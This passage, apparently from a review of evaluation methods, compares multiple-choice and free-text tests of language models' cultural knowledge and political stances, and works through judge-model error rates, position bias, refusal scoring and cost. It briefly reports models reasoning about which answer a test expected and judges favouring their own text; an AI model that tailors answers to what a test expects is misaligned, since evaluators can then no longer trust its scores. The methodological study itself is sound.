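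Where multiple choice remains useful, one proposal is to change the scoring to discourage guessing, for example by deducting points for wrong answers and letting the model leave questions blank. With four options and a deduction of one third of a point, blind guessing gains nothing on average, since 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly scores 0.60 − 0.40/3 = 0.47, the same as under the correction for guessing. But a model that recognises what it does not know can now avoid deductions by leaving those questions blank. Guessing still raises the expected score if the model can eliminate two options, because the expected gain is then 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 0.33 points.

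Other proposals concern the questions themselves. Test writers could use educators' rubrics to detect ambiguous questions. They could also write pairs of questions with the same options but different correct answers, so that a model that ignores the question gets one of the two wrong. For Saltmouth, the second question might ask what neighbours bring to a funeral, with the loaf of bread as the correct answer.

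The main objection to removing the options is that someone then has to decide which free answers are correct. If the reference answer is "a small wooden oar", "a miniature paddle" should probably count, but a program that compares the exact words would reject it. "Something for the boat" is harder to judge. In the competition, Ousidhoum and colleagues reduced words to their basic forms and removed accents before comparing them. This still fails in languages with many word forms. One team had people check its system's Persian answers, and they scored it 18 percentage points higher than the program had. If errors of that size were common, they would explain over half of GPT-4.1's 33-point drop. Persian is a difficult case, though, so the error is probably smaller in English, where the model still averaged only 59.4% on short answers.

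Looser matching creates the opposite error by accepting wrong answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to score answers by similarity of meaning because a close answer can be culturally wrong. Having a croissant for breakfast, for example, is not the same as having cake or bread. A judge model could make finer distinctions, but it also makes errors. Bhatti and Alam's results depended on the scoring method. When they trained models to reason step by step, judged correctness improved, but scores based on matching strings of words gave mixed results.

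People within a culture also disagree. In *BLEnD*, an average of 3.16 out of five local people (63.2%) gave the most common answer to a question. The short-answer version accepts the minority's answers too, but five people cannot supply every common answer in a country. The multiple-choice version avoids this problem by making the majority's answer the only correct one, which hides the disagreement. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to such questions in either format. They argue that asking what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub invites a stereotype, because no single answer is right. They prefer questions about what members of a group regard as part of their own culture, with answers that the model generates itself.

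Balepur and colleagues want to keep multiple choice. They argue that having people or judge models score replies to typical user requests is closer to real use, but is hard to extend to every subject, difficult to reproduce and easy to game. This supports using both formats to test cultural knowledge. Multiple choice can show with little effort whether a model can distinguish one country's customs from another's, while short answers are needed to estimate how it will answer a user who offers no options.

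### What only free text reveals

A wrong choice on a multiple-choice test reveals little about the error behind it. Myung and colleagues had people examine GPT-4's wrong short answers and found several kinds of error. For West Java, the model often answered questions about food with "seblak", one of the region's best-known dishes, whatever the question was. For Azerbaijan, it invented a famous basketball player and sometimes replied in Turkish. For North Korea, 18.3% of the responses examined used words that only South Koreans use. Multiple-choice options in English could not have revealed the Turkish replies or the South Korean vocabulary.

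Tests in Arabic show a similar contrast. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about conversations and on translation between Standard Arabic and dialects. According to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI*, the strongest models scored in the mid-90s when they picked the culturally appropriate answer, but produced the right dialect for the target country in only about half of cases. Their text could be fluent and correct in meaning but in the wrong dialect, an error that a Moroccan user would notice at once but a multiple-choice score would not reflect.

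Longer texts also show which parts of a culture a model mentions unprompted. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short passages about, for example, a person from China having dinner or a person from the United States reading a favourite book. The passages covered 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics, with 500 replies for each combination. GPT-4o-mini picked out the dishes, books or other items in each passage, and a program looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each item one identifier across all languages. "Peking duck" and its Chinese name therefore count as the same dish.

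Zhao and colleagues calculate four scores from these items:

- *Granularity* measures how specific the items are. A named dish scores higher than "vegetables".
- *Diversity* is the number of different items.
- *Culture specificity* is the share of items that Wikidata links to the country in the prompt.
- *Culture consensus* is the overlap between two languages, the number of items that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

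In the paper's example about an American reader, three English replies mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once, for a diversity of 2 and a specificity of 100%. Three German replies mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Their diversity is 3, and their specificity is 67% because *The Hobbit* is British. The Chinese replies include Proust and Jane Austen but no American title.

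Overall, Zhao and colleagues found that models tended to show stronger cultural awareness in English, but no single score is enough to establish this. A model that served Peking duck in all 500 Chinese dinners would have a specificity of 100% and a diversity of 1, although its answers would reflect a cliché more than knowledge. The scores also depend on what Wikidata contains, so a local dish without an entry cannot count in the model's favour. Branco and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues leave open how to interpret such differences in practice.

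Free text can also show which country a model assumes when the prompt names none. Branco and colleagues point out that people rarely add "in Spain" to a question about their own daily life, whereas most cultural tests name the country, which helps the model. If a user asks when people have dinner without naming a country, the model has to assume one, explain that the time varies, or ask which country the user means.

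The language of the question strongly affects this assumption. In 2026, seven American and Chinese models answered 60 questions of this kind in both languages, under three different system prompts, and people labelled each of the 2,520 replies by the country it described. In Chinese, the models mostly described China. In English, they described the United States, compared several countries or gave a generic explanation. Both the American and the Chinese models showed this pattern. Other factors also matter, since replies to a separate set of open questions about culture leaned clearly towards countries such as Japan. The first clear signs of that lean appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example replies, rather than during the earlier training on large amounts of text.

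*Location Not Found* (2026) also tested questions that name no place but have different answers in different places. It found that chat training strengthened the lean towards globally dominant answers, usually American ones. Where several places share a language, models favoured those with larger populations. The scoring distinguishes answers a model gives as correct from those it mentions only for contrast, as in "unlike in the US". A search for country names would have confused the two.

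Models can revert to a default when the answer options are removed, even if the prompt names the country. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well models' answers matched documented behaviour in five English-speaking countries and in 70 others. The table shows the English-speaking countries' advantage in percentage points when the prompt gave no further evidence about local values.

| Model family | Choosing an answer | Writing freely |
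|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7.9 | 21.8 |
| Gemma | −1.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen | 11.2 | 23.6 |

In multiple-choice tests, Gemma appears to do slightly better on the other 70 countries than on the English-speaking ones. In free text, it scores 26 points higher on the English-speaking countries. The models could often recognise the documented behaviour of people in the other countries, but were less likely to describe it unprompted. A developer who used only multiple-choice tests would have concluded that Gemma had no gap in favour of English-speaking countries.

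## Open-ended evaluation and the reliability of its scores

People, too, answer differently when they aren't given a list of answers. In the 1970s the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked two comparable groups of people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, and the other chose from a card with five answers. The table gives the results as reported in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982).

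| Answer | With the card | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% ("stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not on the card | 17.0% |
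| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not on the card | 14.9% |

Only 1% of the people with the card gave an answer that was not on it, but nearly 60% of those without it did. Schuman and Presser then wrote a new card based on the free answers. It still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, and results with and without the card still differed. The card also affected comparisons between groups. Men valued pay and advancement more than women did when they chose from the card, but not when they answered freely.

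The effect still appeared after the American presidential election of 2008. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% of voters picked the economy from a list of five issues as the one that mattered most to their vote, while 35% named it when asked without a list. Of those asked without the list, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five.

None of this proves that free answers are better. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) quotes Schuman and Presser's conclusion that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", although they thought it would be a serious mistake to drop such questions. Closed questions came to dominate surveys because free answers were harder and more expensive to code and analyse, as Geer (1991)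 explains in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*. Judge models, which classify or score another model's text, now do this work cheaply, but they also make errors.

### The protocol

An open-ended evaluation has six steps. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) carried out all six in *IssueBench* to find out which side language models take when they help people write about politics.

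1. *Choose realistic tasks.* The researchers collected 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. From these they drew 212 political issues, such as AI regulation, and 3,916 writing requests with a gap where the issue goes. One request asks for a "poeem", because they kept the users' spelling.
2. *Vary the wording.* They put every issue into every request in three framings, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This makes 2.49 million prompts, of which they used 636,000, based on 1,000 of the requests.
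3. *Sample several replies.* Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, at a temperature of 1.
4. *Classify each text.* A judge model put each reply into one of six classes: only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal.
5. *Check the judge against people.* Two of the researchers labelled 500 replies, and a third settled their disagreements. They then tried 13 judge models with eight different instructions and kept the combination that came closest to the human labels.
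6. *Aggregate.* For each issue they calculated the share of replies in each class. They counted a model as having a clear stance if at least half of its replies fell into one class.

With neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It mostly wrote for or against 111 of them and was mostly neutral on 69. The threshold for a clear stance is half of the replies, which is generous because 51% agreement counts the same as 99%.

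### What researchers ask the model to write

Asking a model to write about a political issue is a suitable test because people actually make such requests. Other designs use tasks that few users would give a model but that are more closely linked to survey data or to a theory of values.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, had models invent survey respondents. A prompt might ask the model to imagine ten random people and write down their answers on a topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each answer as for, against or neither. If six of the ten are for and four against, the model's score on the topic is 60%, which the researchers can compare with the share of real people in favour in the World Values Survey. They wrote the prompts in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese and named no country, so that only the language suggested whose opinions to imagine. The design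 produces a spread of opinions instead of a single answer. It also avoids asking the model for its own opinion, because the researchers expected direct questions to produce too much agreement. But it measures how the model describes a population's opinions, and a model could describe Danish opinion perfectly and still argue for something else when a Dane asks it for advice.

Stories allow a less direct approach. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages each and asked three people per language for the moral of each story, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models did the same task. Because there is no correct moral, Wu and Piper compared how much the morals varied. For example, one reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that people with plenty should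 share. Nearly all the models' morals were more alike across languages than people's were. But human readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, so readers' approval is poor evidence that a model represents their culture.

Wu and Piper also checked the human-written morals and replaced about 12% of them because they looked too much like AI output. This could have exaggerated the difference between people and models, but the direction of the main similarity results didn't change when they put the discarded morals back.

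In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires on authoritarianism, such as one calling for more law and order instead of more civil rights, and had them reason about each in writing instead of choosing from fixed answers. Three judge models from different regions, Gemma 4 (United States), Falcon H1R (Middle East) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (China), then rated how far each reply agreed with the statement. A reply counted as authoritarian only if all three judges rated it as authoritarian.

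AI companies use similar methods on their own products. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A judge model scores the replies from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. This catches faults that a label of "for" or "against" would miss, but it depends more on the judge, because amplification is harder to recognise than a stance.

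Researchers can vary the instructions for the reply as well as the question. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the testing company Vals AI asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Ozerov varied the language, the country where the model was supposedly being used, and the form of the reply. When the models had to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the test expected.

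### Repeated replies and prompt wording

A model can support a proposal in one reply and oppose it in the next. Rystrøm and colleagues measured self-consistency as the correlation between a model's scores on the same topics across repeated replies. Repeated samples drawn from the human survey answers had correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. All six models were less consistent, especially in languages other than English.

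Low consistency also limits how well a model can appear to match a population. In the standard theory of measurement, the highest correlation that two imperfect measurements can show is

highest observable correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If a model's self-consistency is 0.40 and the human figure is 0.75, even a perfect match between the underlying opinions would produce a correlation of only √(0.40 × 0.75), or about 0.55. The best match in the study was about 0.4, so some of the apparent distance between the models and the populations may be noise. Consistency predicted a good match better than skill in the language did.

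The *IssueBench* results look far steadier. Between any two of the eight models, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence of their stances was at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise would have increased the divergence, so little noise can have remained, probably because Röttger and colleagues collected 5,000 replies per issue and framing. If a model takes one side of an issue half the time, ten independent replies estimate that share with a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 5,000 replies, the error is 0.7 points if all the replies are independent, and 1.6 points if the five replies to each prompt are always the same. Free text can thus give a reliable average even when a single reply provides almost no evidence of a model's stance.

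Scores still depend on the prompts, however many replies are collected. OpenAI's models scored close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but were less objective on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having the largest effect. An average over all five versions therefore depends on how many charged prompts the test contains. In Ozerov's test, most models, including American ones, wrote more favourably about China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. None of these languages gives the "real" answer, so a report of the result needs to state which language was used.

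Small differences between models' scores may not be reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives models pairs of opposing requests, such as defending Democratic health policy and defending Republican health policy, and scores whether the model helps equally with both. Four of the six models scored between 94% and 97%. Anthropic warns that results may vary between runs by somewhat more than the published margins of error, so the order of these four means little.

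### Replies that take no position

The problem of scoring replies that pick no side returns in free text. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about China. It criticises the government in 40 replies (−1 each), supports it in 20 (+1 each), gives a mixed answer in 10 (0 each) and declines to answer in 30. Ozerov's published charts let the reader score refusals and other non-answers in three ways, which would give this model three different results:

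- counted as 0: (20 − 40) / 100 = −0.20;
- counted as +1, on the view that silence serves the government: (20 − 40 + 30) / 100 = +0.10;
- left out: (20 − 40) / 70 = −0.29.

The same answers can make the model look critical of China or favourable to it, depending on how the evaluator scores refusals. This choice matters less for most recent Chinese models in Ozerov's test, because they rarely refuse.

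Unusable replies cause similar problems. Rystrøm and colleagues collected 300 replies for each combination of model and language. After they removed those in the wrong language or without the invented respondents, between 111 and 299 remained. In the worst case, the result is based on 37% of the replies, which may differ from those removed. They had already dropped Llama and Mistral models from the study because these did not follow the instructions or answered in English regardless of the prompt's language.

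Judges also disagree about evasive replies. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between two judges' even-handedness scores was for Llama 4. As a judge, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

### How judge errors change the results

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of agreeing replies that it recognises as agreeing, and its specificity is the share of the other replies that it correctly rejects. Suppose that one model truly agrees with a statement in 30% of its replies and another in 50%, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The judge will report

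first model: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41,

second model: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.55.

Both figures are too high, and the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.70 here. Collecting more replies would reduce random error but not correct this bias.

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

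true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate),

where the false positive rate is 1 − specificity. For the first model this gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30.

Einwiller and colleagues used this correction, and they needed it because their three judges together recognised only 38% of the authoritarian replies in a set of 200 that people had labelled. They wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Both rates are low largely because all three judges had to agree before a reply was flagged. If the judges' errors were independent, three judges who each recognised 72% of authoritarian replies would all agree on only 37% of them (0.72³), and three who each wrongly flagged 31% of the other replies would all agree on only 3%.

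With these error rates, a true gap of 20 points appears as 7 points. Correcting for the errors restores the gap's size but magnifies the uncertainty. If the judges flag 10% of a model's replies, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03) = 20%. If their real sensitivity is 0.30 instead of 0.38, which a check on 200 replies might not reveal, the share is 26%. For this reason, EuroLLM's corrected rate of 52.1% has a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 100%.

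Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If 1% of a model's replies were authoritarian, these judges would flag about 3.4% of all replies, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged replies would be false alarms. Einwiller and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 neutral prompts from *IssueBench*, where authoritarian replies were rare. Most judge models made too many errors on these replies, so the researchers had to train one judge further on replies that people had labelled.

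Judges do much better when the categories are simple. GPT-4 matched the human labels almost perfectly in the Political Compass experiments, where it only had to tell agreement from disagreement. Röttger and colleagues' judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average F1 score of 0.77 across the classes (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect judge scores 1). It scored 0.88 when they merged "only for" with "mostly for" and "only against" with "mostly against", and it almost never confused the two sides. Their data are therefore better evidence of which side a model takes than of how one-sided it is. Both scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 500 replies to pick the best of 104 combinations and to measure its accuracy.

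A judge model that does well on one task may not do well on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judge models on three benchmarks, and 11 of them moved by four or more places from one benchmark to another. Researchers therefore need human labels for the kind of text they are studying. OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-5 thinking, against model answers written for the purpose, but did not report how often it agreed with people. GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models it judged.

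### Agreement between judges

Many studies check one model judge against another, which is cheaper than paying people. Anthropic's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the same verdict on even-handedness as GPT-5 in 92% of cases and as Claude Opus 4.1 in 94%. Human raters in a similar test agreed 85% of the time.

Much of the agreement in these figures could arise by chance. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two judges who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree on 0.90² + 0.10² = 82% of them. An agreement of 92% is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 56%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may also agree because they share a mistake. High agreement between them shows that the result does not depend on one judge, but it is weaker evidence that the result is right.

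Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different judges gave the models. For even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with Claude Sonnet 4.5's at above 0.99, while GPT-5's correlated with them at 0.86. The lower correlation for GPT-5, which comes from another company, is a reason to include judges from more than one developer. Six models are few for a correlation, particularly when one of them, Llama 4, scored far below the rest.

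Wu and Piper's results show that two judges can agree on most labels and still differ widely on how much human and model morals differ. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each moral with the basic values it expressed, from a list of ten that included security, benevolence and power. They agreed on 85.3% of the labels and ranked the values by frequency in much the same order. But GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals, and Gemini in only 4.8%. For morals written by models, the figures were 2.6% and 0.1%. Both judges therefore found that the list fit people's morals less well than models' morals, but the gap was 33 percentage points according to GPT-4o and 5 according to Gemini. Wu and Piper had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate, and they advise using the labels only for comparisons.

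### The judge's language and culture

An evaluation across languages needs a judge that is equally accurate in all of them. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 30% of its replies in both English and Danish, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its specificity is 80% in English and 70% in Danish. The judge will correctly count 27% of all replies as agreement in each language, but will wrongly count another 14% in English and 21% in Danish, for totals of 41% and 48%. A reader would mistake this 7-point gap, which comes entirely from the judge's errors, for a cultural difference.

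Such differences are likely. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites four studies in which judges gave lower scores to texts in languages with little training data, as well as evidence that judges prefer familiar text, including their own. These findings may not fully apply to a judge that classifies opinions rather than scoring quality, but they are a reason to check a judge separately in each language. Rystrøm and colleagues relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four languages. The same model translated the prompts, which they checked by hand, and was one of the six models tested.

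The culture of the judge may matter even within one language. A reply that praises obedience to one's parents might look authoritarian to one reader and polite to another. Einwiller and colleagues therefore chose judges from three regions. They also require the judges to be unanimous to condemn a reply, which prevents any single judge from condemning it but lets one lenient judge clear it. Human annotators bring a culture to their labels too. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that their few annotators shared a background, and that others might have reached different conclusions about which models were most worrying. Correcting the results with those labels moves them towards these annotators' view of authoritarianism.

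### Position bias in judges

Some evaluations show the judge two texts and ask which is better. The judge may favour a text because of its position, much as a model favours an option in a multiple-choice question. Wang et al. reported this bias in judges in 2023. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which cites their paper, adds that the bias is strongest when the texts are close in quality. Positional bias in multiple-choice questions is likewise strongest when the model has only a slight preference among the options.

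Positional bias persists in newer judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. GPT-OSS-120b chose the summary in the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24% of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, compared with the 50% expected if each verdict were random.

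*Reliability without Validity* measures how far the share of wins for the first text departs from one half. Among its 21 judges, this ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two positions 69% of the time. Reasoning models and the most capable models generally did better, but of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, only Gemini stayed below 0.05. A judge can have a low value and still reverse its verdicts when the texts are swapped. For example, a judge would score 0 if it chose the first position in half of the pairs and the second in the other half, regardless of which text was there.

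The same judge can also favor the first position in one study and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repeatedly judged answers to 29 questions, and on 21 of them it chose the answer it saw first in most of its verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it judged pairs of summaries. It chose the same position in 300 pairs even when their order was swapped, and in 273 of those it chose the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in 794 of 795 such pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral.

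The usual remedy is again counterbalancing, where the judge sees each pair of texts in both orders and a reversed verdict counts as a tie. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, instead use one statistical model to estimate the quality of the texts along with position bias, a preference for long texts and each judge's severity. They report that this takes far fewer comparisons.

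Judges that classify one text at a time cannot favour the first of two texts, but they still choose from a list of classes or points on a scale, so open-ended evaluation moves the closed question from the model under test to the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests six judges for bias towards positions in the list of scores by rotating it so that each score appears equally often in every position. Einwiller and colleagues reversed the order of their response options. The 17 models' average rates in the two orders correlated at 0.93 for closed answers and 0.73 for free text, while the average over all models moved by only about 0.03 in either format. Free text was therefore no less sensitive to the order in this test, although part of the lower correlation may come from variation between replies and judges' errors.

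### Cost

Open-ended evaluation costs more at every stage. A closed test can need only one token per answer, and the survey test of decision models showed that 95,200 such answers can cost little more than a dollar. A 300-word reply takes about 400 tokens, which the judge then has to read along with its instructions. In *IssueBench*, those instructions were up to 380 words long. Each of the eight models gave five replies to each of 636,000 prompts, so the judge had to classify 3.18 million texts per model, or about 25 million in total. The researchers ran the open models on 128 specialised processors provided by Intel, with further computing from the Allen Institute for AI.

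Most studies can be far smaller. OpenAI's set has about 500 prompts and Anthropic's has 1,350 pairs, and a study of a single issue would need only a fraction of the *IssueBench* prompts. Human labeling is harder to reduce. If a person needs two minutes per reply, two people need about 33 hours in total to label 500 replies, and a study in four languages needs four such sets. Cost also affects the choice of judge. Einwiller and colleagues describe their judge as a compromise between accuracy and cost, and expect that more expensive judges could make the results more valid.

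## Whether closed answers match free text and behaviour

A survey score is of little use if the model behaves differently outside the survey. To test this, researchers can ask a model about the same topic in several formats and check whether its answers agree, or check whether its survey answers predict its choices in a task. Suppose a model calls family "very important". If this answer reflects a value, the model's essay on what makes a good life should also give family a prominent place, and it should tend to protect family events when managing someone's calendar. For a chatbot the two tests overlap, because most of what it does is write text.

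### Closed answers and free text

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, compared four formats:

- *Closed:* the model picks a number on the survey's own scale.
- *Closed, reversed:* the same scale runs the other way, so that 10 means "never justifiable" instead of "always justifiable".
- *Free text, clear stance:* the model responds to a proposition, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and has to take a side.
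- *Free text, unconstrained:* the model responds to the same proposition and may express itself freely.

The study used ten World Values Survey questions and Hofstede's 24 questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 answered as a married, educated, 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, in English and in the country's main language. GPT-4o then converted each free-text answer into a point on the survey's scale. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these conversions and agreed with 95.7% of them.

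For the World Values Survey they counted exact matches with a country's answer and also gave partial credit. On an ordered scale,

credit = 1 − |model's answer − country's answer| / (number of options − 1),

so a model that answers 7 where the country's answer is 9 on a ten-point scale earns 0.78. The table averages the five models' scores, with partial credit first and exact matches in brackets, both in per cent.

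| Country and language | Closed | Closed, reversed | Free text, clear stance | Free text, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, German | 63.4 (34) | 70.5 (36) | 71.9 (32) | 79.3 (40) |
| Germany, English | 69.2 (44) | 70.9 (34) | 60.4 (28) | 72.4 (32) |
| United States, English | 58.6 (34) | 55.1 (28) | 68.8 (38) | 66.8 (40) |
| Bangladesh, English | 72.8 (52) | 72.9 (44) | 77.6 (46) | 71.6 (48) |

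Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when they can answer freely. They found that the ordinary closed format earned the most partial credit in only 13.3% of cases in the countries' own languages. The averages support a narrower conclusion. For Germany, unconstrained text scored 16 points higher than the closed format in German but only 3 points higher in English, and for Bangladesh it scored slightly lower. When only exact matches counted, the closed format beat both kinds of free text in English for Germany and Bangladesh. Each country had only ten questions, so one answer changes a model's exact-match score by 10 points, and small differences mean little.

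The table omits Bengali because the published figures contain an error. For all five models, the Bengali scores under the last three formats are identical to the English scores under the first three. One of the two sets must be wrong, so the English row for Bangladesh is also uncertain.

Reversing the scale raised most models' partial credit, often by 3 to 15 points, but lowered GPT-4's score for the United States from 73.9 to 49.4. Because the shifts went in both directions, the averages in English barely changed. The reversal also changed what each number meant, as in Khan and colleagues' order tests, so position bias may not be the only cause.

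On Hofstede's questions, Kabir and colleagues measured how well each model ranked a country's scores on the six dimensions. For the United States, the average correlation rose from 0.35 in the closed format to about 0.76 in free text. For Germany, the correlation stayed near zero or below in every format. In Bengali, it fell from 0.38 to −0.36 when the model had to take a stance and to −0.22 when it wrote freely, and the replies often contained little reasoning. Only free text produced statistically significant correlations, but there were just three among 60 tests in English, about as many as chance would produce.

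The models ranked the three countries perfectly on a dimension in 14 of 60 cases with free text and in 7 with the closed formats. A random ranking would be perfect one time in six, or in 10 of 60 cases on average, so this is weak evidence for either format.

The formats in this experiment differ in content as well as in the freedom they allow. The closed Hofstede question asks the model to say, as the man from Berlin, how important pleasant colleagues are. The free-text version presents the proposition that such colleagues are of utmost importance "for the Germans". A model can agree with that as a fact about Germans, so the switch to free text partly turns a value question into a knowledge question.

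Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion in favour of free text. They compared four Chinese and four American models on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a study of 17,370 people in 62 societies, and used a jury of language models to score the open answers. They avoided direct questions because chatbots had learned stock replies, such as ChatGPT's reply that it had no values. This is a good reason to question a model indirectly, but it does not show that the jury's scores are more accurate than survey answers.

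### Models that change rank between formats

Merzlyakova and colleagues found that changing the question format moved models by different amounts, which matters more than a uniform shift would. They gave three small models 360 questions from a test of gender stereotypes and the 158 survey questions mentioned earlier. Each question was presented as multiple choice, as a statement with an agreement scale, and without options. A stereotype question might describe a boy and a girl who speak to their maths teacher, and then ask who is bad at maths.

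Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, mainly because models declined to name anyone more often when they wrote freely. The judge model counted refusals, hedged answers and some irrelevant replies as "unknown", so part of the improvement may come from the scoring.

On the survey questions, Mistral 7B came closest to American respondents in multiple choice and in free text, but was furthest from them on agreement scales. Gemma 12B showed the reverse. The way agreement ratings are converted into percentages may explain part of this. Suppose a model rates its agreement, from 0 to 1, with the statements that men are more honest politicians (0.2), that women are (0.4) and that there is no difference (1.0). Merzlyakova and colleagues divide each rating by the sum of all three, which gives 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. In multiple choice,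 the same model might pick "no difference" every time. The scale therefore produces a more even distribution, which tends to look more like that of a divided population, even though the model's opinion is the same.

### Why another study found consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reported a more favourable result. They used GPT-4 to write questions for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, on controversial topics such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The set contained about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on a topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The larger models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, were relatively consistent on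 all four comparisons.

The choice of measure explains much of the difference between Moore and colleagues' results and those of Kabir and colleagues. Moore and colleagues reduced each answer to a stance, usually "supports" or "opposes" and sometimes "neutral", and measured how far the stances moved apart. A model that calls abortion "always justifiable" in one format and "mostly justifiable" in another keeps the same stance, but its answers would not match exactly on a ten-point scale. Averages can also hide reversals. With two stances, a complete reversal scores about 0.46 on their measure, so a model that reversed itself on one question in ten and did not change on the others would average only about 0.046.

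Consistency also depended on the topic. Models were more consistent on women's rights than on euthanasia, and more consistent on uncontroversial topics in general. A tendency to answer "yes" may contribute to this. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the English questions on uncontroversial American topics, compared with 65% on controversial ones, so a model that always answered "yes" would look more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. Moore and colleagues also found that models without chat training were more consistent than chat models. Since models without chat training often spread their answers almost evenly over the options, their consistency may partly reflect a lack of opinion.

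Whether closed answers match free text therefore depends in large part on the model and the question. A large model asked whether it supports a policy will often take the same side in free text. Disagreement between formats is more likely with a small model, a contested topic or a score that depends on exact scale points. In the Political Compass experiments, which forced models to take a stance on contested topics, two older models often switched sides between formats.

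### Survey answers and ratings of actions

A model could answer a survey the same way in every format and still act inconsistently with its answers. Shen and colleagues tested this using their World Values Survey questions. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten everyday situations with two opposing actions, and GPT-4 removed those that were unrealistic or irrelevant to the value. The models then rated how much they favoured each action. Shen and colleagues correlated these ratings with the probability the model had given to the corresponding end of the survey scale.

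Most correlations lay between 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means the survey answers account for 9% of the variation in the ratings. The highest correlations, about 0.4, came from two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters when the researchers took the survey answers from the models' written replies. For some smaller models, the correlation was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

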